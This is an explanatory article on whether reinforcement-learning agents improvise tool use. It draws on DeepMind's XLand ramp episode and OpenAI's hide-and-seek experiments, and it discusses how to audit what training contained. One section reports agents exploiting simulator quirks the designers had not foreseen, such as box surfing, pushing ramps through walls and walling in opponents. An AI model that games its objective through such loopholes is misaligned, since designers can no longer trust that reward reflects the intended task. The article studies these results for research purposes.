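# Improvised tool use by reinforcement-learning agents in worlds whose solutions were absent from training

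## Background: reinforcement-learning agents, generated worlds and tool use

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind put a simulated agent into a world where a purple pyramid stood on a raised floor with no ramp leading up to it. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it to the pyramid. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) reports that the program that built the training worlds could not have produced this obstacle.

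The episode looks like improvised tool use by an agent trained through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. How strongly it supports that reading depends on what the agent had practised and on how "tool" is defined.

### The agent, its reward and its value estimate

An agent is a program that controls something, in this case a capsule-shaped body in a simulated 3D space. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the simulator then computes what happens next and issues a numerical reward. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that tend to lead to reward become more likely.

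XLand is the generator of worlds and games that DeepMind built for this research. An agent in XLand receives a colour image from its own viewpoint, a signal for whether it is holding something, and a statement of its goal. If the goal is to be near a purple pyramid, the reward is 1 at every step the agent spends near the pyramid and 0 at every other step. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. The best policy is to stay put if the pyramid is beside the starting point, but if it is behind a wall, the agent has to look for it and earns no reward while searching.

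Training tries to raise the expected total of these rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The agent sees only what is in front of it, which is called partial observability. A policy that used only the current image would lose track of the pyramid as soon as the agent turned round, so the network keeps a running memory of the episode. This memory means the agent can still respond to what it tried ten seconds earlier in a zero-shot test, where it gets no further training on the task and its weights stay fixed. XLand also leaves the reward out of the observations, so an agent that stays beside the pyramid must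 have recognised from the image that it is in the right place.

Besides choosing actions, the network predicts how much reward is still to come. In the ramp episode this prediction, called the value estimate, rose sharply once the agent had the frozen slab and the pyramid in view. Stooke and colleagues take the rise to suggest that the agent understands it has found a solution. But the estimate may have risen only because the agent saw a slope, since in many earlier episodes a slope up to the goal had come shortly before reward. Either way, the rise came after the slab was in position, so it is poor evidence about whether the agent was trying to build a ramp when it threw the slab.

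### Generated worlds and tasks from outside the generator

An agent that trains in one fixed world may learn only a sequence of moves that works there. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from a small grid world modelled on the trap-tube test from animal research, in which the agent needs a stick to get at a reward inside a tube. The better agent, which had an added incentive to explore, solved its one training world in all five runs. It then failed in versions that changed the layout, the colours or which object looked like the stick, except where a change happened to reproduce the original.

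The usual remedy is procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes the worlds, so the agent keeps meeting new ones and memorised moves stop working. XLand's algorithm lays tiles on a grid, following rules about which tiles can be adjacent, and then places objects and players. The training distribution is the set of tasks an agent can meet this way, with the probability of each. It can be enormous. Stooke and colleagues put the number of distinct layouts on a nine-by-nine grid at more than 10^16. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that an agent of the final generation met about 4,000 worlds and 3.4 million tasks.

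A held-out task comes from the same generator as the training tasks, but the agent never trains on it. An out-of-distribution task is one the generator could not produce, or could produce only with negligible probability. If the agent's goal is to be near a pyramid, a new maze with the pyramid in a different corner is a held-out task. A pyramid on a ledge with no way up is an out-of-distribution task, provided the generator's rules guarantee a way up.

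A "negligible" chance of a task appearing in training should be given as a number. Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 test tasks by hand and describe many of them as either out-of-distribution or extremely rare, which are different situations. A type of task that turns up once in 100,000 draws would still appear about 34 times in 3.4 million, which may be enough for an agent to learn something from. Researchers also use terms loosely. DeepMind, for example, calls both generated and hand-written test tasks "held-out".

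### What "absent from training" can mean

"Absent from training" may mean that the agent had never seen this exact world, that it had never met this kind of obstacle, or that the skill it used had never been useful to it before. People conflate these meanings, which support quite different claims.

It is easy to test an agent in a world that was absent from training. With 10^16 possible layouts and 4,000 training worlds, nearly any fresh draw will be new to the agent, and XLand's designers also screened the training tasks for collisions with the test set. Success in such a world shows that the agent did not merely memorise layouts. The failures in the grid world show why this matters, but such success is still generalisation within the training distribution. Wenke and colleagues argue for replacing one overall score with several test sets, each with its own type of change. However, none of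 their changes altered the underlying problem of using a movable object to reach a reward inside a tube.

Showing that a kind of obstacle was absent from training requires knowing the generator's rules, because no sample of its output can prove that it never produces that obstacle. The claim about the ramp world is that such an obstacle was absent. If that claim holds, the agent coped with a situation outside its training distribution, but it may not have invented a technique. Perhaps throwing objects around when no reward was in sight had led to reward in thousands of other tasks, and in this world the same habit happened to leave a slab leaning on a ledge.

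To support a claim that an agent invented a skill, one would have to show that no training task rewarded the behaviour, which is very hard to do. A stronger claim would require showing the same for the parts that make up the behaviour. XLand does not come close to meeting this stronger condition. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a sphere that rolls away, which a player can stop by freezing it. They also imagine a goal object out of reach on a higher floor, which a player may best reach by manipulating another object. The second example illustrates a possible task rather than one the agents are known to have met, and the training generator's rules may well have excluded it. But early in training the agents also earned reward for making a goal true, then false, then true again, which gave them good reason to pick up and move objects.

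So grabbing and freezing objects could both have been useful long before the test, and combining them to get past a missing ramp may have been the new part. Hide and seek, another of the hand-written tests, is similar. It was not among the training games, but some of those games required an agent to see another player while that player pursued some other goal.

### Affordances and tools

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal. An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent, so it depends on the agent as well as the object or place. In XLand, for example, each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object motionless for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or player from the world for three seconds. A player with the freeze gadget can freeze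 a slab propped against a ledge and climb it, but the same slab may slide away under a player with the tagging gadget.

A slab lying flat on the floor is a borderline case of an affordance. An agent can lift or throw it, but can climb it to the ledge only after propping it up as a slope. A broad definition counts the climb as an affordance of the flat slab because a few actions would make it possible, but by that standard nearly every loose object affords nearly everything. A strict definition counts the climb only once the slab is in place. The strict definition is more useful for testing because it distinguishes an agent that recognises an existing slope from an agent that sets out to make one.

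Definitions of tool use come mostly from the study of animals. The most influential is Benjamin Beck's, from 1980. By his definition, an animal uses a tool when it uses a loose external object to change the form, position or condition of something else or of itself more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the object during or just before use and be responsible for orienting it properly. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*, a brain-imaging study, quotes Beck as saying of his own efforts that after 15 years he had "not been totally successful".

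The most important borderline case here is a chimpanzee that stacks two boxes and climbs them to reach fruit. Beck counted this as tool use, but St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, do not. Their definition requires the user to control a freely manipulable object in order to alter a target through a "dynamic mechanical interaction" or to mediate a flow of information, and stacked boxes are static. They argue that neither the stacking nor the climbing is tool use by itself, and that if the animal took a long break between the two, it would no longer meet Beck's condition of holding the tool just before use, although nothing important would have changed.

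The frozen slab is much like a stack of boxes, so by this reasoning it is not a tool. It has a better claim than the boxes, though, because the freeze wears off after five seconds, and the agent must climb almost immediately after acting on the slab or freeze it again. Beck's definition is hard to apply for a different reason, which is that the slab got its orientation from a throw. St. Amant and Horton treat control as a matter of degree, and count a thrown object as a tool only if the thrower controls where it goes and intends it to have a mechanical effect. They would exclude an object that an animal tosses randomly into the air. Applying their definition to the slab would therefore require evidence of whether the agent aimed the throw.

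Later definitions broaden the concept in some ways and narrow it in others. Beck's 2011 revision, with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup, admits objects that are attached to something but still manipulable, such as a hook on an anchored string. Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023), in *Robot tool use*, accept static arrangements as well as dynamic ones, which would include the boxes again. But they require the robot to attach the object to its gripper and manipulate it purposefully, so reaching a goal by random exploration does not qualify. Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, favour a narrower concept, "tooling", in which the user keeps hold of the object while it acts on the target, which excludes all throwing and dropping. Of the 201 forms of tool use they identified in the standard catalogue of animal cases, only 81 qualified.

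Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, propose keeping the broad category but dividing it by whether the user holds or releases the object and whether the effect is mechanical or informational. A vulture that drops a stone on an egg releases the stone for a mechanical effect. If the slab fits any of these categories, it fits that one, with the agent itself changing position. The dispute is still open. Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Impacted Bones*, compare five definitions and warn that the choice of definition may affect how one views a primate's abilities.

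A loose definition of tool use is enough for judging artificial agents. Tool use is handling one object in order to change the agent's relation to another object or place. The ramp counts as a tool if the agent handles it for that purpose. Whether a behaviour is called tool use matters little in any case. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment in which woodpecker finches that use tools did no better on physical reasoning problems than finches that do not, even though the problems resembled the birds' natural tool use.

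In work on language models, "tool use" usually means calling software, such as a search engine or a calculator. The definitions above were not written for this kind of tool use, which has its own tests.

### What "emergent" adds

Behaviour is emergent when no reward, demonstration or instruction asked for it directly. If an agent is rewarded only for being near a pyramid, walking up a slab to get there is emergent. Whether a behaviour is emergent depends on what the designers specified, not on whether it is novel. A trick can emerge in the first week of training and then be practised for billions of steps, until it is as well rehearsed as anything else the agent does. Calling the use of the ramp emergent therefore doesn't answer any of the three questions about what was absent from training.

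Whether the agents use tools intentionally is also an open question. DeepMind wrote of "glimpses of tool use" and said that the agents' behaviours often look accidental yet occur consistently. It also published clips of the same agents using objects to reach the pyramid in several different ways. A single clip cannot show that a behaviour is consistent, so the consistency needs checking. Colbourne and colleagues describe how two sightings of puffins apparently scratching themselves with sticks became widely reported evidence of tool use in the species. The film of one sighting lasts eleven seconds, and the stick touches the bird for less than one second.

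## Checking whether the tool was learned in training: the hide-and-seek experiment

An agent that consistently uses an object in the same way is probably not doing it by accident, but it may have learned the trick in training. A tester has to rule that out before calling the trick improvised. The best-known case of tool use learned in training comes from OpenAI, where simulated agents played hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek and came to build forts, climb over walls with ramps and ride around on boxes. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) presents the result as evidence that competition can lead agents to discover tools. Every training arena contained at least three boxes and two ramps, so the agents did all this in a familiar kind of world.

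### The arena and the reward

The arena is a square 18 metres across in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed fixed walls and rooms. An agent can move, grab an object just in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the other team can't move it while it is locked.

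The simulator gives each hide-and-seek agent the position and velocity of whatever is in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, whereas the XLand agents work from images. The network treats boxes and ramps as separate types of object from the start. The agents had to learn what ramps were useful for, but not how to recognize them from pixels.

An episode is one game of 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 steps, the preparation phase, and nobody earns any reward during that time. After that, the reward at each step is

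$$r_t^{\text{hiders}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if no seeker sees any hider} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_t^{\text{seekers}} = -\,r_t^{\text{hiders}}$$

Everyone on a team got the same reward, so a hider gained nothing by hiding well while a teammate stood in the open. The only other term in the reward was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the arena. Agents got nothing for touching, moving or locking an object, as OpenAI also says in its own account of the experiment, so all the tool use that followed was emergent. The discount factor was 0.998, which meant a reward 96 steps away still counted more than 80% as much as an immediate one. This made work at the very start of the preparation phase worth doing.

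The agents trained by self-play, competing against copies of themselves. Hiders and seekers shared one policy network, and whenever one side improved, the other faced a stronger opponent. During training, a separate network estimated value with access to the whole arena, including what the agents could not see. When this network was limited to the agents' own view, training with the same amount of computing never got past the stage at which seekers use ramps.

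### Six strategies, each a response to the last

Baker and colleagues ran the training three times and identified six stages. The episode counts below are theirs, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Team that adopts it | Episodes played by then (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
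| Building forts | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into forts | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking ramps out of reach | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking boxes before building | Hiders | 458 million |

These figures are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues report that their standard model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage.

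Running away works for hiders only as long as seekers are bad at chasing. Once the seekers improve, a hider does better with something solid in between, and the hiders learn to push boxes together or against walls and lock them. A good fort leaves the seekers losing a point at every step, however well they chase. It also changes what a ramp is worth to them. Write V(a | b) for the reward that seekers can expect from strategy a when the hiders use strategy b. Then, roughly,

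$$V(\text{ramp} \mid \text{no fort}) < V(\text{chase} \mid \text{no fort}), \qquad V(\text{ramp} \mid \text{fort}) > V(\text{chase} \mid \text{fort})$$

Dragging a ramp wastes the seekers' time when the hiders are out in the open, but it is the only thing that helps against a fort. The seekers still took another 75 million episodes to learn to do it. The hiders learned to counter it in only 10 million, perhaps because they already knew how to drag and lock things. During the preparation phase, they moved the ramps to the edge of the arena, locked them there and built their fort far away.

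The researchers expected the contest to end at this point, but about 270 million episodes later, seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock every box they weren't using before they built anything, which is a lot of work for a small team. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had found this defence, probably because the smaller teams ran out of time. A team's reward is therefore not a reliable measure of whether it has learned something new.

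A sequence like this is called an autocurriculum. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a series of challenges that learners generate for one another as they adapt. A challenge here is a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. The fort, for example, changes how well using the ramp works compared with other strategies. The paper calls the result "exploration by exploitation" because each agent only pursues reward, but ends up trying new things as its opponents keep changing which actions earn reward.

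Competition doesn't guarantee progress of this kind. Leibo and colleagues point to games such as rock-paper-scissors, where players can cycle endlessly through the same few strategies, and they warn that agents which forget how to beat old strategies may do the same. In hide-and-seek, the number of stages also depended on the world. Baker and colleagues got all six stages with random walls, but only four without walls, and two when they also cut the teams to one agent each. In that last case, the hiders just ran away, holding boxes as shields. Agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes, and so with the least data per update, never reached the fourth stage. The researchers also think that this game probably has no more than six stages.

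### Tricks that the designers had not foreseen

Box surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this even when it isn't touching the ground. Grabbing an object ties the agent to it, so a seeker that stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forward takes the box along. The seeker needs the ramp first because the boxes are too high to climb from the floor.

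The agents also found other gaps in the physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results, reports that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. According to Packt Hub's report on the experiment, seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In early versions the arena had no boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, whereas Packt Hub describes endless running as a rare outcome. The designers stopped this with outer walls and the penalty for leaving.

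In one variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing had "definitely" surprised the team. Their surprise shows only that they hadn't thought of the behavior, and isn't evidence that the seekers improvised it. By the time anyone watched a seeker surf competently, training had rewarded surfing in many episodes. If the same seeker then surfed in a new arena, it would be repeating something it had learned.

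The experiment also shows how easily a tester could miss that history. To follow the stages, the researchers recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, during and after the preparation phase. Fort building stood out in these figures. Box surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such statistics are ambiguous, since the distance a box moves doesn't show its direction. A tester with only these averages might well have concluded that the agents had never surfed in training. A better check would count the behaviour itself, for example the episodes in which a seeker holds on to a moving box while standing on it. Running this check on copies of the agent saved at several points in training would then show when the surfing began.

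### Comparison with agents that seek novelty

Competition is one way to get agents to do things that nobody explicitly rewards. The main alternative is intrinsic motivation, in which the agent earns a bonus for novelty. Baker and colleagues tried two forms of it in the hide-and-seek arena, without the game. In count-based exploration, the bonus for reaching a state s is

$$r(s) = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

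where N(s) is the number of visits to that state so far. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent keeps looking for states it has rarely seen. In the other form, random network distillation, one network learns to imitate the output of a fixed random network, and the agent earns more where the imitation is poor, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states.

The results depended on how the researchers defined a state. When they used only the boxes' positions, the count-based agent moved around a lot and regularly handled the boxes. When they added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or used everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, the agent moved less and handled the boxes much less. When a state includes many numbers, an agent can keep reaching new states without doing anything useful. With the full observations, random network distillation did slightly better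 than counting. The researchers conclude that novelty-seeking, unlike competition, needs a person to choose the interesting quantities in advance.

This is a fair point about scaling, but the comparison is weaker evidence about tool use. The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, and a box can move a long way without serving any purpose. The claim that competition produces more human-like behaviour rests mainly on watching the agents. The novelty-seeking agents also had nobody to hide from, so it is not surprising that they built no shelters.

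### Transfer to other tasks

To find out what the agents could do outside hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues designed five single-agent tasks with the same actions and kinds of objects. For four of them, they replaced the trained network's final layer with a new one and fine-tuned the network on the task. They compared the result with a network that started from random weights and with one pretrained by count-based exploration. For the fifth task, Object Counting, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory.

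| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
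| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

Shelter Construction is the most revealing of the five. The agents had built shelters for themselves over hundreds of millions of episodes, yet this gave them no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder instead. According to OpenAI, the agent can clearly move objects precisely, but a small amount of further training is not enough for it to use that skill in another context. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills are "entangled", meaning bound up with the situations in which the agent learned them. They suspect that where pretraining did help, the agent was reusing its representation of the scene rather than its skills.

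They repeated the tests with copies of the agent saved at each of the six stages, and the results also fit this explanation. On Lock and Return, later copies did better, and the last-stage copy beat the first-stage copy by 20%. On the two building tasks, the first-stage copy, which had not yet learned to use any tool, did about as well as the rest. So the agents seem to have carried over memory and navigation more than anything they had learned about handling objects.

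Sequential Lock comes closest to a test of tool use in a new setting, since the rooms have no doors and the agent must climb ramps to move between them. But seekers had been climbing ramps since about the 100-millionth episode. The agent also practised the new task during fine-tuning, with extra reward for getting closer to its next target. A good score after that shows that earlier experience made the task easier to learn, but not that the agent could have worked out what to do on its first attempt.

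Baker and colleagues ran one zero-shot test. They put trained agents into arenas with up to six hiders, up to four ramps, or more boxes than usual, and found that the hiders' reward fell only gradually. These tasks were technically out of distribution, because the training generator never produced that many hiders or ramps, but they required more of the same behaviour, such as locking four ramps instead of two. The score is also hard to interpret because the arenas were unfamiliar to the seekers too. If the seekers coped badly, the hiders' reward would have held up even if the hiders had also got worse.

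The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can discover tool use during training. They began with random behaviour and found a use for ramps, and later a use for boxes that their designers hadn't thought of, with no reward for either. But they had between tens and hundreds of millions of attempts in which to learn what worked, while an agent in an unfamiliar world has perhaps a few minutes and can't update its weights.

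One could test for improvisation by removing both ramps and leaving the seekers another object that they could use to get over the wall but that had never helped them before. Baker and colleagues report no such test. The robotics researcher Marc Toussaint raised much the same issue in Quanta Magazine when he asked whether such work aims to train agents for "one particular niche" or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems they have never encountered.

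### What later work changed

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, later reproduced the first four stages in a simpler arena with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. Their method starts most episodes partway through a game, from saved situations in which the agents were still learning fast. They illustrate the benefit with a game in which a player must win n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row to get any reward. Random play succeeds about once in 3^n attempts, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. If the player practises the last round first and works backwards, the experience needed grows only in proportion to n. Using a ramp to reach a hider also takes a series of steps that is rewarded only at the end.

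This method makes it harder to establish what training contained. While the seekers were learning to use ramps, Chen and colleagues' program most often chose situations in which the seeker was close to a wall, where it was likely to use a ramp. A list of the objects in the arena would not show this extra practice, so a tester would also need to know the distribution of starting positions.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a work on training curricula, varies both the opponents and the environments during training, then tests the agents zero-shot in levels designed by people, against opponents they have never met. This comes closer to Toussaint's question than fine-tuning does, but fine-tuning remains in use. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) cites Baker and colleagues for the method and gives each agent another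 10 million steps of training on every test task, on the grounds that zero-shot transfer is unlikely to succeed in its combat game.

Baker and colleagues expected skills to transfer better once agents trained in more varied environments. Recent work on language models gives this some support, although it uses text games, not physical tools. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that playing such games against themselves improved models by up to 10% on eight reasoning benchmarks. In *GameSmith* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write more games, bringing the total to 29 families, and found that transfer grew with the number of families. Most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model's play, which raised a small model's average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave the best result on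 six of nine benchmarks, but training on a single game was better where the benchmark required the same skill as the game.

*AgentGarten* (2026) repeats hide-and-seek with agents that start from a pretrained model. One hider and one seeker act by writing short programs, and they keep written notes from one round of five games to the next. The hiders built a shelter by the fourth round and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth, so both behaviours appeared within 50 games, compared with about 100 million in 2019. The abstract describes this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but the researchers caution that the numbers are not directly comparable because their agents already had general knowledge of objects and tools. The notes were empty when the experiment began, but the model had very probably been trained on text about ramps. A record of every arena such an agent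 has practised in is therefore not enough to establish that a use of a tool is new to it.

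## Listing what the training worlds contained and ruled out: XLand

An agent that learns from scratch in generated worlds is easier to audit than one built on a pretrained language model, because one program produced every world it entered. But that program's rules show only what the agent could have encountered. Finding out what it did in those worlds requires records of its training. Those records would be large, since each final XLand agent took about 200 billion steps, according to DeepMind, which comes to some 220 million episodes.

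The name XLand refers to both a simulator and a training generator, which an audit has to keep separate. The simulator can run any task that someone writes by hand, including the world with no ramp. The generator is a program that produces only some of those tasks. The out-of-reach goal object that Stooke and colleagues imagine is possible in the simulator, but whether it was possible in training depends on the generator's rules.

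### How the generator builds a world

A world in XLand is the starting state of the simulation. It consists of a fixed landscape, a set of loose objects and the players, all with their positions. The landscape is a rectangular grid of tiles with walls around it. A tile can be flat floor at one of six heights, a ramp facing one of four ways, or a diagonal piece. The program builds a world in these steps:

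1. An algorithm from 2016 called Wave Function Collapse picks a square of the grid and draws a tile for it at random.
2. It updates the probabilities for the remaining squares so that only tiles that fit can follow. If the first tile is a ramp up to the second level, for example, the square at the top of the ramp has to continue at that level.
3. It repeats this until every square has a tile.
4. The program finds the largest connected piece of exposed floor and makes it the playable area.
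5. It stretches the tiles by random amounts, sets random lighting and sometimes mirrors the layout.
6. For each object, it draws a starting point from a probability map that is zero everywhere outside the playable area, and puts the object at floor level there.

Steps 4 and 6 exclude the obstacle in the ramp test. Neighbouring tiles can fit together and still leave some places unreachable. In a separate calculation, Stooke and colleagues gave each square of a five-by-five grid one of the six heights at random. Only about 0.07% of 200,000 such layouts let a player get from every square to every other. A generator that scattered objects over the whole grid could easily put some on ledges that players can't climb.

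The steps do not remove the ledges, however. If 60 squares of a world are connected and another 20 form a plateau with no ramp, the 60 squares become the playable area, and nothing in the published description suggests that the plateau is removed. The agents may therefore have seen many ledges without ramps during training. But they should never have seen a goal object on top of one at the start of an episode, so what was new to them is narrower than "a ledge with no ramp".

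The word "connected" also needs checking, because movement in XLand can be one-way. A player can drop from a high floor to a lower one but needs a ramp to get back up. Stooke and colleagues state that training had no regions from which a player could not escape. Step 4 does not guarantee this by itself, because a playable area whose squares are all reachable from one another might still border a pit outside it. Their estimate of the number of possible layouts counts only those with no path out of the accessible region, but they do not list this condition among the generator's steps. Their unqualified statement about training is good evidence that the generator enforced the condition, though a tester with access to the code should still confirm it.

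Stooke and colleagues also selected most of the training worlds by how often an agent got reward in them. They began with one open room and trained the agent to find a yellow cube. At intervals, their program altered a copy of an existing world and had the agent play it for 100 episodes. It kept the copy if the agent got reward in at least one episode but fewer than half, so the worlds became harder as the agent improved. Later training was based on these worlds, with some layouts mirrored and the objects in new positions. The researchers also added worlds with a central island or door-like bottlenecks, which they had rarely seen among the others.

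This selection makes the frequencies hard to work out from the rules, since they depend on what one particular agent managed to do. It doesn't affect which worlds were impossible, because the program could select only from worlds the generator could make.

### Objects, gadgets and actions

Loose objects vary in size and come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). Each test world has 12 objects, one for every combination of colour and shape, so three of them are slabs. Stooke and colleagues say they generated training tasks similarly, so the agents were probably familiar with slabs.

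An agent can move, turn, look up and down, grab an object and use its gadget. It cannot jump, so it needs a slope to get onto a higher floor, and the generator supplies fixed ramps for this purpose. Objects start at floor level, so a training world would not normally begin with a slab propped against a ledge. A slab could still tip over or slide into that position once the physics simulation starts.

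Each player gets one gadget, drawn at random with equal chances. The freeze gadget works only on objects and freezes them for five seconds, or about 37 of the episode's 900 steps. The tagging gadget returns its target to where the target started the episode, so a player can use it to undo whatever has happened to an object.

### Goals and their reward

A goal in XLand is a combination of simple conditions, each of which is either true or false at a given moment. There are four relations from which to build them:

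| Relation | When it is true | Number of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A player is holding the object with its beam | 18 |
| Near | Two things are at most one metre apart (a player is 1.65 metres tall) | 54 |
| See | A player has the thing in view, or nothing blocks the line between two objects | 74 |
| On | A player or object is touching the top of a floor of a given colour | 66 |

The numbers come from counting the entries in Stooke and colleagues' full list, and they add up to the 212 conditions the paper reports. The paper's prose mentions five floor colours, but the list has six, and with five the total would be only 201. DeepMind's announcement gives an example goal with a red floor, a colour that isn't on the list. An audit should rely on the list the generator used and treat examples in the text as illustrations.

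A goal joins conditions with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or". The training games had at most three options per goal and three conditions per option. One of the researchers' own examples has two options:

$$g = \big[\text{hold(me, purple sphere)} \wedge \text{near(me, yellow sphere)}\big] \vee \big[\text{near(me, yellow sphere)} \wedge \text{see(me, opponent)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, yellow sphere)}\big]$$

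If φ_ij is condition j of option i, with the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, the reward in state s is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \; \min_j \; \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every condition in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Suppose the agent is standing empty-handed beside the yellow sphere, with an empty-handed opponent in view. The first option gives min(0, 1) = 0 and the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the agent gets a reward of 1 for that step.

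None of the 212 conditions involves slabs. The relation "on" applies only to floors, so no condition involves one object resting on another either. No goal could therefore have required an agent to fetch a slab, stack objects or lean something against a ledge. If an agent did any of these things, the behaviour was emergent in the sense used here.

Training could still have rewarded handling slabs indirectly. Many goals depend on who can see what, and a slab can block a view. DeepMind reports that its agents used objects to block visibility and to retrieve other objects. In addition, 54 conditions require a cube, sphere or pyramid to touch a floor of a certain colour. If that floor is higher up, an agent may be able to throw the object onto it from below. The agent could have developed a habit of throwing things at ledges this way, and might then have applied it to slabs.

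### Why holding out test worlds is not enough

As a safeguard beyond the generator's rules, Stooke and colleagues kept particular games and worlds out of training. They made a set of distinct worlds and a set of games in which no two were equivalent, even if the objects' colours were swapped. They divided both sets between the final test and a validation set, which they used to steer training. The program rejected any training game or world that matched one of these, including recoloured versions of the games.

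The test set combined 1,678 world-game pairs with seven different co-players to make 11,746 tasks. The validation set had another 2,900 pairs. The researchers also kept their hand-written tasks out of training.

This procedure prevents an agent from practising on the test itself, but it removes very few possible worlds from training. The two sets contain at most 4,578 worlds. Even if all were nine-by-nine grids, they would make up less than one in two trillion of the possible layouts of that size. The researchers describe a wider margin between the validation and test sets, excluding anything "within a certain distance", but they don't give the distance. For training, they mention excluding only collisions.

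Suppose the generator could have put a pyramid on a ledge with no ramp. Excluding only the exact test world would have left all similar worlds available for training, such as one with the same ledge one square further along. An agent could have practised building ramps in thousands of these worlds and then passed the test in a world it had never seen.

A tester who wants to rule out a kind of obstacle has to define it as a property that a program can check, then reject every world that has it. One such property is that the goal object starts outside the playable area, and XLand's placement rule has the same effect as rejecting worlds with that property. Goals that refer to floors need a separate check, since a floor of the right colour might exist only on an unreachable plateau. Stooke and colleagues describe a function that adapts a world to a game so that everything the game mentions is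 present and exposed in the playable area. They write that they "can" generate worlds this way, which leaves it unclear whether every training task went through the function.

### The audit table

The table below groups the factors relevant to the ramp test by what the published rules establish about them. "Supplied" means that training offered the opportunity, not that the agents took it, except where a goal could reward the behaviour directly.

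| Feature of training | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing fixed ramps | Supplied | Ramps join the levels of the playable area |
| Carrying cubes, spheres and pyramids | Supplied, and some goals rewarded it directly | "Hold" conditions, and "near" conditions for pairs of objects |
| Getting an object onto a particular floor | Supplied, and some goals rewarded it directly | "On" conditions |
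| Freezing a rolling object | Supplied | Half of the players have the freeze gadget, and spheres roll on slopes |
| Loose slabs to handle | Very probably supplied, but in no goal | Similar generation to the test worlds; list of conditions |
| The exact test games and worlds | Ruled out | Rejection of collisions |
| A goal object that starts out of reach | Ruled out, apart from a possible rare bug | Objects start in the playable area |
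| An inescapable pit | Ruled out, according to the researchers | Direct statement; the published steps don't fully explain it |
| A goal object that becomes unreachable during an episode | Uncertain | The rules cover only the starting state |
| Climbing a loose object as a shortcut | Uncertain | No rule prevents it, and the paper has no count |
| Propping up a slab and freezing it | Uncertain | Each part was possible; the paper has no count of the combination |

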